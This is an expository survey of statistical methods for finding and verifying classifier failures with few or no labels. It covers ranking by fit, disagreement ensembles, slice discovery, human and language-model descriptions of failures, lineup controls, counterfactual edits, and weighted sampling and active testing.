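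The aim was to test whether the scores alone could show how much a set-up was losing by adding them together. One statistic was the share of designs that the verifier rated more than 99% likely to be feasible. Another compared the spread of the two scores. Each statistic gave one value for a whole set-up, not for a single design.

On 32 engine set-ups, the first statistic correlated at 0.70 with the gain from discarding infeasible designs first, and the second correlated at 0.73 with the share of the possible improvement that adding the scores achieved. Both also predicted the result for a set-up left out of the fitting better than the average of the other set-ups' results did. But when Cieślak and Łubiński added seven set-ups in which language models solved mathematical word problems, the correlations fell to 0.02 and −0.14, and both statistics predicted slightly worse than the average did.

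Leaving out one engine set-up at a time was a weak test because the other 31 came from the same task. An earlier warning was that the correlation for the second statistic had the opposite sign to the one the researchers' explanation implied. Cieślak and Łubiński therefore make no label-free claim, but they note that they tried only three statistics and that a learned combination, or predictions for individual cases, might do better.

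### What a second model can catch

A second model is a more promising check because it may not share the first model's mistakes. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) flag a test input when other models disagree with the original one. This works if the other models agree with the original where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. They found the first condition easy to meet, since all the models learn from the same labelled data. The second is harder because the other models often make similar mistakes, which makes the accuracy estimate too high.

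Chen and colleagues try to increase disagreement on the errors:

1. Train several models on the labelled training data, and optionally use the unlabelled test inputs as well.
2. Flag the test inputs on which too few of these models agree with the original one.
3. Give each flagged input a provisional label that differs from the original answer, such as the most common answer among the new models.
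4. Train a new group of models, with the provisional labels as additional training data, and repeat from Step 2.

The new models can expose the original model's error on an input even when they are wrong about it too. If they were not trained on toy animals and give ten different answers for a picture of one, most of them will disagree with the original model. On 59 image and text tasks, the method gave better results than earlier methods. On iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs, it reduced the error in the estimated accuracy by at least 70%.

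Chen and colleagues prove that the method finds most errors if the new models are mostly right where the original model is right, keep disagreeing with it on the flagged inputs, and either are right or give varied answers on the errors not yet flagged. They make no explicit assumption about the test distribution, but a team can't check the first and third conditions without test labels. These untested conditions are perhaps more plausible than the assumption that the failure rate is unchanged at every level of fit.

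In the toy-animal example, suppose a second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 40 of the 100 new images. Disagreement flags the other 60, but the 40 stay at the best-fit end. Adding more models of the same kind may not flag many of those 40. If the models all learned to associate grass with cows from the same photographs, they will all call a camel on grass a cow. A model trained on photographs with the background removed would be more likely to disagree.

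## What can be learned by looking at the two ends of the ranking?

A team can use a ranking to find where failures are likely to be common, but someone has to look at the images to learn what kind is failing. In the running example, an inspector might open the 50 worst-fit and the 50 best-fit of the 2,000 test images, along with a random sample from the 1,900 in between. She sees the classifier's answer for each image but not the correct one. She notes what the images in each set have in common, and the team hopes to turn her notes into a description of a weakness, such as "the model fails on photographs taken at night".

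A person can often see the correct answer in an everyday photograph, so looking at the image amounts to labelling it. Labelling is harder for the worst-fit images, many of which are unclear to people too, and it may be impossible without the right training. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022) looked at groups of chest X-rays on which a pneumonia classifier did badly. They could see that the X-rays in some groups had very high contrast or a letter "R" at the side. But none of them was a radiologist, so they couldn't tell whether the X-rays in other groups had anything medical in common.

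### What turns up at the worst-fit end

Low fit has several ordinary causes. An image may be ambiguous, such as a photograph of a cat and a dog when the classifier can give only one answer. It may be damaged, for instance by blur or a dirty lens, or show something unfamiliar, like a breed missing from the training data. It may also not belong in the test set, such as a photograph of an empty field taken when the camera went off by accident. More training data would help most with the unfamiliar images. Ambiguous images may need a clearer labelling rule, and damaged ones may need a cleaner lens. The photograph of the empty field has no correct answer.

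d'Eon and colleagues describe the bottom of several such rankings. They ranked inputs by loss, which is high when a model gives the labelled class a low probability, so they needed labels. Among photographs of faces, the worst cases were a mixture of covered, badly lit, blurred and badly framed faces. Many of the worst ImageNet photographs had unexpected labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel holding a piece of pizza. The worst Amazon reviews almost all had the wrong label, for example a rating of four or five stars on a review that called the product a waste of money. On most of the datasets, d’Eon and colleagues thought that these cases said more about quirks of the data than about systematic faults in the model.

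Wrong labels don't affect a ranking by fit, because the statistic doesn't use labels. A clearly negative review can get a high fit whatever rating someone attached to it. Blurred and badly framed pictures would probably still fill much of the worst-fit end of the ranking.

Their own method, the Spotlight, looks for groups of similar inputs instead of single bad cases. It uses the features $x_i$ from the network's last hidden layer and gives each input a weight that falls with its distance from a centre $\mu$:

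$$k_i = \max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\right)$$

The method then chooses the centre $\mu$ and the precision $\tau$ (a higher $\tau$ makes the group smaller) to maximise the weighted average loss while keeping the total weight above a minimum. One group it found consisted of Amazon reviews in Spanish. The model had been trained only on English text and consistently classified these reviews as negative.

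The size of the group matters. On the photographs of faces, a group of 0.1% of the images was difficult to describe, while a group of 10% had a much lower average loss. d'Eon and colleagues chose 2% for images, which would be 40 of the 2,000 test images. A team without labels could use poor fit instead of loss to find groups of similar images with low fit.

### What turns up at the best-fit end

The best-fit images are the ones the model processes in the usual way. The inspector can check whether any of the model's answers for these images are plainly wrong, and look for anything the images share apart from their class.

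Another of the Spotlight's groups contained reviews that mention customer service, such as returning a product. The model confidently classified these as negative, even when the customer was happy. With labels, these mistakes showed up as high losses, but a ranking by confidence would place them near the best-fit end, along with other confident errors that no label-free statistic is sure to catch. Someone inspecting that end might notice that many of the reviews classified as negative mention returns, and could then search the test set for reviews that mention returns but praise the seller.

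Finding a shared cue doesn't show that the model relies on it. In the earlier example of cows and camels, 99% of the cow photographs show grass. If the inspector picked 50 cow photographs at random, all of them would show grass with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. So she should expect to see grass in nearly all of the best-fit cows, whether or not the classifier uses it. The useful photographs are the rare ones that show an animal on the other's usual background, such as a camel on grass or a cow on sand.

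Grouping images by the model's own features may not help with this. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a network that is supposed to tell land birds from water birds but has learned to recognise the background. Its features would mostly describe backgrounds, so the Spotlight could hardly separate the two kinds of bird.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose the inspector finds many night scenes among the worst-fit images. She might conclude four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

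| Claim | What it would take to support it |
|---|---|
| These images share a property | A written definition, and a count by people who don't know which set each image came from |
| The property is more common here than elsewhere | The same count in a random sample, with an allowance for other properties that could have stood out |
| The model fails more often on images with the property | Correct answers for images with and without it, chosen regardless of their fit |
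| The property causes the failures | Versions of the same image that differ in this property and nothing else |

The inspector needs the random sample because a property that is common at the worst-fit end may be common everywhere. If she looks only at the two ends, she may also miss ways that both differ from the middle, such as having more night scenes. Mixing the sets together before she looks keeps her from finding problems just because she expects them.

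The first two claims in the table don't require correct answers, but the claim about failure rates does. It also requires images chosen regardless of fit, because the model may fail much more often on low-fit night scenes than on night scenes in general.

Showing what causes the failures is harder still. Night photographs are often blurred because the camera needs a longer exposure, so a classifier that fails on them may be failing because of the blur. The team could darken a sharp daytime photograph that the classifier gets right and see whether the answer becomes wrong, then repeat the test by blurring the original without darkening it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments of this kind to evaluate explanations of language models' behaviour. It also describes a model that answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data wrongly paired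 prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. An inspector could notice the Russian answers without seeing the data that caused them.

### Eighteen night scenes

Say that 20% of the test images are night scenes, and the inspector counts 18 of them among the 50 worst-fit images. If fit had nothing to do with night, she would expect about 10. The binomial probability of 18 or more is

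$$P(X\ge 18)=\sum_{k=18}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{50-k}\approx 0.006$$

This looks like strong evidence, and it would be if she had decided to count night scenes before opening any images. But she would have been just as struck by an excess of snow, crowds or animals facing away from the camera. If she could have noticed any of 30 independent properties, each with the same small chance of standing out this much, the probability of finding at least one is

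$$1-(1-0.0063)^{30}\approx 0.17$$

Even if there were no real pattern, an inspector would therefore report one this striking about one time in six. To bring that rate below 5%, she would have to see at least 20 night scenes out of 50 before reporting a pattern. Testing 2,000 images at once raises the same problem, so the team controlled the false discovery rate there.

The figure of 30 is only a guess. Real properties overlap (many night scenes are also blurred), which usually makes a chance find less likely than 17%. But the inspector can also adjust a property, from "night" to "night or dusk" to "poor light", and each version adds another opportunity for a chance find.

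She can avoid the guess by testing the idea on images she hasn't seen. After looking at the worst-fit 50, she writes down "night" and a rule for what counts as a night scene, then counts the night scenes among the next 50 images in the ranking. If she finds 18 again, the probability of about 0.6% needs no correction, because she tested only one property.

The calculation also assumes that she knows the 20% exactly, which she might if the camera records the time. Otherwise she has to estimate it. Suppose she looks at 50 random images and finds 10 night scenes. Together with the 50 worst-fit images, that makes 28 night scenes among 100 images, and a random split of those 100 would put 18 or more of them in the worst-fit half about 6% of the time. With 200 random images, 40 of them taken at night, the probability falls to about 1.6%. So the random sample should be much larger than the sets from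 the two ends.

Even a real excess of night scenes among the worst-fit images shows only that night scenes tend to have a low fit. By the earlier estimate, about 27 of the 50 worst-fit images are failures and 23 are successes, so the 18 night scenes among them could all be failures or all be successes. The inspector has seen few of the other 382 night scenes, which are elsewhere in the ranking. The classifier may be less confident on night scenes but just as accurate.

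### Patterns at the end of a meaningless ranking

A ranking can show clear patterns even when it means nothing. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. To find out whether each number, which they call a neuron, stands for some concept, they ranked sentences by the value of one neuron and read those at the top.

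The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between collections of text, even though the model was the same. In a collection of Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking something out of a briefcase or a pocket. The Quora questions alone would suggest an obvious interpretation of the neuron, but it doesn't fit the sentences from the other two collections.

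To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values for a neuron. Others contained the sentences that ranked highest along a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers. The rest contained random sentences.

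| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values in a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions gave patterns as often as real neurons, mainly because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often close together and about the same thing. The four collections also occupy different regions of BERT's space, so each has different sentences at the far end of a given direction. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

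A few odd inputs can also appear at the end of many rankings. In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of all the top-ten places, but removing them didn't make the illusion go away. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, whose counts ranged from about one to more than three patterns for every two sets.

The linear probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues used to predict failure ranks questions along a single direction, much as a BERT neuron ranks inputs, although the neuron doesn't measure fit. The questions at the probe's worst-fit end would probably share a theme even if the probe's weights were random. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found a particular weakness, even if the probe predicts failure well overall.

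Almost any ranking by features will look meaningful when compared with a random sample. A team that uses such a ranking should therefore also rank the same inputs with random weights and check whether the inspector finds patterns just as easily. The team can also check whether a pattern appears in a second collection of inputs, preferably from a different source.

### How often are people's descriptions right?

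In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can look at a set of mistakes made by a model and correctly describe where it does badly. Their model detected objects in everyday photographs. They chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and counted a photograph as a mistake if the model missed the object.

The study compared three ways of making the slices that participants looked at. Domino describes each image with features from CLIP and then searches for clusters of similar images where the detector's predictions differ most from the labels. CLIP is a separate model that matches pictures with captions. PlaneSpot clusters images using the detector's own features and confidence, and favours large clusters with many errors. The baseline was a random selection of the detector's mistakes. Each method supplied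 four slices per object, for a total of 60.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each worked through 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them:

1. The participant saw 40 random photographs of the object and the detector's overall accuracy on it.
2. The participant then saw 20 photographs from the slice, with red borders around the detector's mistakes.
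3. The participant wrote a description of the group on which the detector does badly, marked the photographs that matched it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

Three participants saw each slice, which gave 180 descriptions. To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find photographs that might match it and kept up to 40 that did. They counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the object. They found the required minimum of 15 matching photographs for 136 descriptions.

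| Source of the slices | Correct descriptions | Average number of matching photographs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over the random mistakes was statistically significant. Overall, 70 of the 136 descriptions were correct, or 51%. No group of participants wrote descriptions without seeing any mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much of the baseline's 35% came from looking at them. Someone might guess, without seeing any errors, that a detector misses small or half-hidden skis.

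Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe, and their descriptions of these slices matched more of the photographs. But for these two methods, the number of matching photographs did not predict whether a description was correct. It had a correlation of 0.06 with correctness and 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two methods.

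Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods are designed to pick out mistakes. In the running example, suppose the classifier fails on 40 of the 400 night scenes, or 10%, the same rate as for all images. A method that selects 20 of those failures produces a slice in which every image is a night scene and every answer is wrong. "Night" describes the slice perfectly, although the classifier is no worse at night than by day.

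The participants often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot (in one, they all saw broccoli on pizza), and all three gave different descriptions for 30%. A team with several inspectors could have each of them describe a slice separately, then check each description that differs.

The percentages depend on how the researchers found matching photographs. CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views. The detector found 88% of the broccoli in the photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical, but 58% across all the photographs of broccoli. The researchers therefore used CLIP to select the comparison photographs too. In a trial with five descriptions, a different way of searching with CLIP lowered the detector's average accuracy on matching photographs from 47% to 30%. The main findings held under each version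 that Johnson and colleagues tried, but the exact share of correct descriptions is uncertain.

An inspector without labels has a harder task than these participants did, because no red borders show her which images are failures. Nearly half of her 50 worst-fit images may be successes, and she can't always tell which. The 73% for Domino therefore probably overstates how well she would do, though an inspector who knows the subject well might do better than the students.

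Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people examples that contradict their description, because people tend to look only for support. The inspector can do something similar without labels by looking for night scenes among the best-fit images. If 10 of the 50 best-fit images are night scenes, about as many as chance would give, darkness alone doesn't explain the low fit of the night scenes at the other end. She should then look for what separates the two groups, such as headlights or a moving camera.

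### Descriptions written by language models

Teams increasingly have a language model do the describing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, built a system that generates questions with known answers, finds those that a model gets wrong and describes what the failures have in common. It writes its descriptions in four steps:

1. A language model describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one.
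2. The system turns the question and this description into features together, so that failures can form a group because of the kind of mistake and not just the topic.
3. It clusters the failures. For each cluster, it selects a few typical failures and a few near the edge, and pairs each of the edge cases with the most similar question that the model got right.
4. A language model reads this selection and writes a short description of the weakness.

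The paired successes are meant to prevent overly broad descriptions. If a model fails on one chemistry question and succeeds on a very similar one, "fails on chemistry" can't be the whole explanation. A team without labels could pair worst-fit images with similar images that fit well, but the comparison would only help explain the low fit.

Many failures don't belong to any group. For the five models on which Huang and colleagues report this figure, the clustering left out between 32% and 51% of the cases. Human raters gave the descriptions average scores of 4.27 for faithfulness, 4.37 for specificity and 4.47 for usefulness, presumably out of 5. These ratings are good, but they may not mean that the descriptions are correct. In the user study, descriptions that fitted the examples well were no more likely to be correct. A stricter test would be to write new questions that match a description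 and see whether the model fails on them more often than on other questions.

Language models can also sort failures into categories that people defined in advance. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested this on 2,316 answers to mathematical word problems, by twelve models in eleven languages. The main category was for answers that mention a necessary detail and then drop or misuse it. A fixed inspector model, Claude Sonnet 5, received each question, the correct answer and the model's response, and looked for evidence of each category. A program then checked the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first that applied.

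The order of the checks mattered a great deal because half of the failures had evidence for more than one category. Depending on the order, the dropped-detail category accounted for 26% to 76% of all failures. Swapping two of the checks changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models.

Beesetty also had native speakers judge 179 of the answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

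$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. The native speakers and the inspector model agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.93. On whether a wrong answer belonged in the dropped-detail category, kappa was only 0.09.

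People could apply the category fairly consistently. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66 on the cases where they gave a definite answer. When Beesetty gave the inspector model the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Most of the problem was therefore in the prompt, and a team would not have discovered this without having people label the same cases.

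Part of the disagreement came from faulty questions. In one pair of problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted a clause needed to reach the reference answer. The models answered the question as it stood, and the inspector model labelled their answers reasoning failures. On this pair, the inspector model used the dropped-detail category about four times as often as the native speakers did, compared with 1.2 times elsewhere. Faulty inputs can therefore look like a model's weakness even after a language model has read every case.

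Another test gave a much better result. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) presents POPPER, a system that uses language models to test scientific hypotheses. Its developers read 20 failed runs and defined ten categories of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then sorted 128 failed runs into these categories, with more than one allowed per run. People checked 30 of the runs and agreed with 93% of the labels.

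This check may have been easier to pass. If the people could see o1's labels, they only had to find them reasonable, whereas Beesetty's native speakers judged each case without seeing the inspector model's verdict. The sample was also small, so if the 93% means 28 of the 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 78% to 99%. Allowing several categories per run probably made the check easier too, because there was no need to decide which one to check first.

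In both experiments, the language model was given the correct answer. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) also includes the correct answer in its prompts, and uses a model to name the failure in each example and then summarise the failures. A team with unlabelled images would have to leave the correct answer out, and the language model would then describe images with low fit, many of which the classifier got right.

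When the test images have no labels, a language model that can read images may be more useful for counting. It could mark each of the 2,000 test images as a night scene or not, giving a full count instead of an estimate from a random sample. The inspector should check some of its marks herself, from both ends and the middle of the ranking, because if the model mistakes dark, blurred pictures for night scenes, that error alone would create an apparent excess of night scenes at the worst-fit end.

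## How can a suspected weakness be checked with a few labels?

The inspector suspects that the classifier in the running example fails more often on photographs taken at night. The team can check this in five steps, listed roughly from least to most effort.

| Step | New correct answers needed | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Compare night and other images in the validation set | None | Taking low fit for failure |
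| Write down a definition and test it on images nobody has looked at | None | Fitting the description to chance features of the images |
| Label random images inside and outside the slice | About 200 | Judging a slice by its worst-fit members |
| Run negative controls | None, but several people's time | Seeing a pattern that any ranking would show |
| Change only the suspected property | None, but realistic edits | Blaming the wrong property |

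### The labels the team already has

Someone first marks which of the 1,000 validation images are night scenes. Suppose 200 of them are, with 36 failures, and the other 800 have 64. The failure rates are 18% and 8%, a gap of 10 percentage points. With rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ images, the 95% interval for the gap is

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}},$$

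or about 4 to 16 points here. So night scenes probably do fail more often, and the team has learned this without a single new label.

The comparison is fair because the suspicion about night came from the test images. If it had come from browsing the 100 validation failures, those same failures would probably have supported it.

A validation set with few night scenes is much less useful. With 20 instead of 200, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way. With none, the team would have to collect new labels to learn anything about night scenes.

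### A definition, and images nobody has looked at

The team can randomly split all 2,000 test images in half before the inspector opens any of them. She searches one half for patterns, and nobody looks at the other half until she has written down what she expects to find there.

Her definition has to be precise enough for someone else to sort images by it. "Night" doesn't settle how to sort dusk, a floodlit stadium or a dark room at noon. Johnson and colleagues published the photographs they had selected with a labelling guide, which gave criteria for deciding whether a photograph matched a description. A quick check is to have two people sort the same 50 images separately. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work.

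The team should also decide, before seeing the result, how large a gap would matter. Johnson and colleagues required 20 points, and they compared each group with all images of the same object, including the group itself, which makes the gap smaller. In the running example, the comparison would be 18% against 10%, a gap of 8 points instead of 10. Night would fall short of their threshold either way. A team could reasonably choose a threshold below 20 points.

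### Random labels inside and outside the slice

The unopened half of the test set should contain about 200 night scenes and 800 other images. The team draws 100 from each group at random, ignoring fit, and has people label them without seeing the classifier's answers. Suppose the classifier fails on 24 of the night scenes and 10 of the others. The failure rates then differ by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 24.

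Drawing equal numbers from each group makes the comparison more precise. A plain random sample of 200 images would include only about 40 night scenes. If the failure rates matched those on the validation data, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points instead of 9.

If the validation and test images are exchangeable, the team can also pool the two sets of labels. That gives 60 failures in 300 night scenes and 74 in 900 other images, a gap in failure rate of about 12 percentage points (7 to 17).

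#### Why the worst-fit images are not enough

Comparing night scenes with other images only at the worst-fit end, where the failures are, saves labels but can hide a real gap or create a false one, because the team chose those images by a score related to failure. Here are two hypothetical versions of the validation set, each with 60 failures in its worst-fit fifth.

| | Night, all images | Other, all images | Night, worst-fit fifth | Other, worst-fit fifth |
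|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gap | 36 of 200 (18%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| False gap | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 44 of 160 (27.5%) |

In the version with the hidden gap, the classifier's confidence drops at night in line with its accuracy. Night images fail no more often than other images with the same fit, but they fail more often overall because half of them are in the worst-fit fifth. Comparing night images with others only within that fifth therefore hides the overall difference.

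In the version with the false gap, the classifier is equally good on both kinds of image, but the fit statistic detects failures better at night. The worst-fit fifth contains 16 of the 20 night-time failures but only 44 of the other 80. The classifier therefore fails more often on the night scenes in that fifth, although it doesn't fail more often on night scenes overall.

### Negative controls

A negative control repeats the inspection on a set of images that should have no pattern to find. The simplest way to make such a set is to shuffle the fit values among the images, so that the "worst-fit" 50 are a random 50. The inspector then examines these 50 without knowing that the values were shuffled. If she finds patterns in several shuffled sets, the pattern she found in the real set is weak evidence of a model weakness.

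Statisticians have a more formal version, the lineup protocol, which *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) credits to Buja and colleagues (2009). An observer sees $m$ plots and tries to pick out the one that shows the real data. The others, called null plots, show data generated as if there were no pattern. A random guess is right with probability $1/m$. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) describes the usual lineup as 19 null plots and one real plot, which makes that probability 5%.

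The 1,000 images in the inspector's half make 20 sheets of 50. The team puts the 50 worst-fit images on one sheet and spreads the remaining 950 at random across the other 19. Then it asks people who haven't seen the images which sheet looks most different. If fit has nothing to do with what the images show, every sheet is equally likely to be picked.

Several observers give stronger evidence than one. If five people guess independently, the chance that two or more of them pick the real sheet is about 2.3%. But they all see the same sheets, so several of them may pick the same random sheet because it happens to look odd. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* adjusts the binomial calculation for this dependence.

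The random sheets may look less random than people expect. *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) describes a lesson whose null plots are maps with the data shuffled between American states. Students are often surprised by how much clustering these maps appear to show.

A lineup also removes the need to guess how many properties the inspector might have noticed. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) points out that one look at a graphic can test many things at once, including some the analyst isn't aware of. In a lineup, the observer looks at the null plots in the same way, so the 5% already allows for all of those properties. The paper also warns that the result depends on people's eyesight and on the design of the plots, so a lineup is not simply an unbiased test.

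The real sheet must not be recognisable from its layout or file names. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) makes a similar objection to plots that show the real data in a different colour from the null data. The real data should stand out only if the difference is statistically significant.

Once the team has a definition of night, it can count the inputs that fit it and no longer needs a lineup for that property. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups* (2014) says that people wouldn't use a lineup in practice if a classical test were available, and *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) recommends visual tests for situations with no numerical one. Here, lineups are useful before anyone has named a property. Observers can say what made them choose a sheet, and the team can test their descriptions on the unopened half.

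When a ranking is based on the model's features, sheets of randomly chosen images are too easy a comparison, as the experiment with BERT showed. Each of the other 19 sheets should instead show the 50 images furthest along a different random direction in the model's feature space.

Another control is to repeat the ranking with a different fit statistic. A pattern that appears under both statistics is more credible. If night scenes are common among the worst-fit inputs when ranked by highest predicted probability, but not when ranked by disagreement between separately trained models, the pattern may come from the statistic. Entropy is too similar to the highest probability to be useful as the second statistic.

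### Changing only the suspected property

The labels can show that the classifier fails more often at night and still leave the team with the wrong explanation. Suppose someone also marks which of the validation images are blurred:

| | Night | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 30 of 120 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Sharp | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 44 of 720 (6.1%) |

These are the same 36 and 64 failures as before, but most of the gap disappears among equally sharp images. Night scenes would then fail more often mainly because more of them are blurred, and a camera with better stabilisation might help more than extra night photographs in the training data. However, a table like this can only include properties someone thought to record, so the team still needs edited images to find the cause.

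The team could take 100 random daytime images from the validation set and darken them. The existing labels remain correct as long as people can still see what each image shows, so the test needs no new ones. Suppose the classifier is now wrong on 15 images it used to get right, and right on 3 it used to get wrong. The failure rate has risen by 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 20. The team should include images that the classifier originally got wrong. If the sample contained only images it got right, the failure rate could not fall, and any edit that changed some answers would look harmful.

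The result needs a control, because the classifier may be sensitive to any edit of that size. One control is to brighten the same images by an equal amount. If that adds only one failure, darkness is probably the cause, but if it adds 10, the problem is not specific to darkness.

A darkened photograph also lacks the headlights, grainy shadows and emptier streets of a real night scene. If darkening doesn't make the classifier less accurate, one of these may still be causing its failures at night. Photographing the same objects by day and by night with a fixed camera would be a better test, but it takes far more work.

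### Finding failures or estimating how common they are

With only a few labels, the team must choose mainly between finding examples of failures and estimating the failure rate. Labelling the worst-fit images first finds more failures, about 27 from 50 labels in the running example, but the 54% failure rate among those images is not an estimate of the rate in the whole test set. Labelling 50 randomly chosen images would give an unbiased estimate of about 10%, though with a margin of error of 8 points.

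Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) point out in *Operation is the hardest teacher* that a representative sample contains about the same share of failures as the full data, so when a model is accurate, people spend most of their time labelling inputs it gets right. One compromise is to sample at random but give suspicious inputs a higher, known probability of being chosen, and then correct the estimate for those probabilities.

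The 100 night scenes and 100 other images are already a sample of this kind. Night scenes make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the test set, so the correct estimate of the test set's failure rate is $0.2\times24\%+0.8\times10\%=12.8\%$, rather than the sample's overall rate of 17% (34 failures in 200 images).

The team can divide the images by fit in the same way. For groups $h$ with $N_h$ images each, the most precise estimate comes from Neyman allocation, which makes the number of labels in each group proportional to

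$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

where $p_h$ is the group's failure rate. The true rates are unknown, but the validation table gives estimates of them. For 100 labels, they lead to 36 in the worst-fit fifth and then 25, 17, 12 and 10. These should turn up about 15 failures instead of 10, and the estimate is as precise as one from 140 random labels.

#### Weighting each input separately

Instead of using groups, the team can give every input its own probability. Suppose it makes $n$ draws from $N$ inputs, with replacement, and draws input $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ each time. With $z_i=1$ for a failure and 0 for a success, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of the failure rate is

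$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

An input that was three times as likely to be drawn counts a third as much. The estimate is right on average because the expected contribution of one draw is $\sum_i \pi_i\cdot z_i/(N\pi_i)$, in which the probabilities cancel.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on image classifiers, with 200 labels per run. The table shows the average number of failures that four of these methods found when they used the highest probability as the fit statistic. The classifiers were most accurate on MNIST (90% to 95%) and least accurate on CIFAR-100 (57% to 66%).

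| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Groups with similar fit | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Probability proportional to poor fit | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

DeepEST, their own earlier method, starts with a random input, then makes most of its later draws from inputs that look suspicious. The 2021 paper reported that DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods. In this comparison, it found 5.5 times as many as random sampling on MNIST, but less than twice as many on the other datasets, where failures are so common that a large multiple is impossible.

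DeepEST also gave some of the least precise estimates of accuracy. Sampling from groups was among the best methods for this, while sampling in proportion to poor fit was the best compromise between estimating accuracy and finding failures. The fit statistic also affected how many failures proportional sampling found. It found only 24.7 on MNIST when it used distance-based surprise instead of the highest probability.

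Confident failures can make a weighted estimate unreliable. Suppose the classifier gives each of its wrong answers on the 100 toy animals a probability of 0.999. If the team samples in proportion to one minus the highest probability, and these values add up to 200 over the 2,000 images, each toy animal has $\pi_i = 0.001/200 = 0.000005$. With 100 labels, the chance of drawing any of them is about 5%. The estimate therefore usually misses all 100 failures, but if the sample includes one, that image adds 100 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average over repeated samples, but a team that samples only once can't rely on that average.

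The team can fix this by giving every input a minimum probability of being drawn. If it makes half of its draws completely at random, no image can add more than 2 points, and the sample should include two or three of the toy animals.

#### Active testing

Active testing also uses unequal probabilities, but can update them after each label. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced it with a second model, the surrogate, which estimates how likely the original model is to be wrong on each input. Inputs with a higher estimated chance of failure get a higher chance of being labelled. The process never labels the same input twice, so the weight for the $m$-th label is more complicated:

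$$v_m=1+\frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

Here $q_m$ is the probability that the process would choose that input from those still unlabelled. The estimated failure rate is the average of $v_m z_m$ over the $n$ labels. If every remaining input was equally likely to be chosen, $q_m=1/(N-m+1)$ and the weight $v_m$ is 1. Suppose 100 of 2,000 images will be labelled. If the first image chosen was three times as likely to be picked as the average image, its weight is about 0.37.

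On standard image datasets, active testing needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. The surrogate has to make different mistakes from the original model. For one classifier trained on only 250 images, using the classifier's own entropy to choose which images to label worked worse than choosing them at random. The best surrogate for that classifier was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, and Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the forest making different errors from the classifier.

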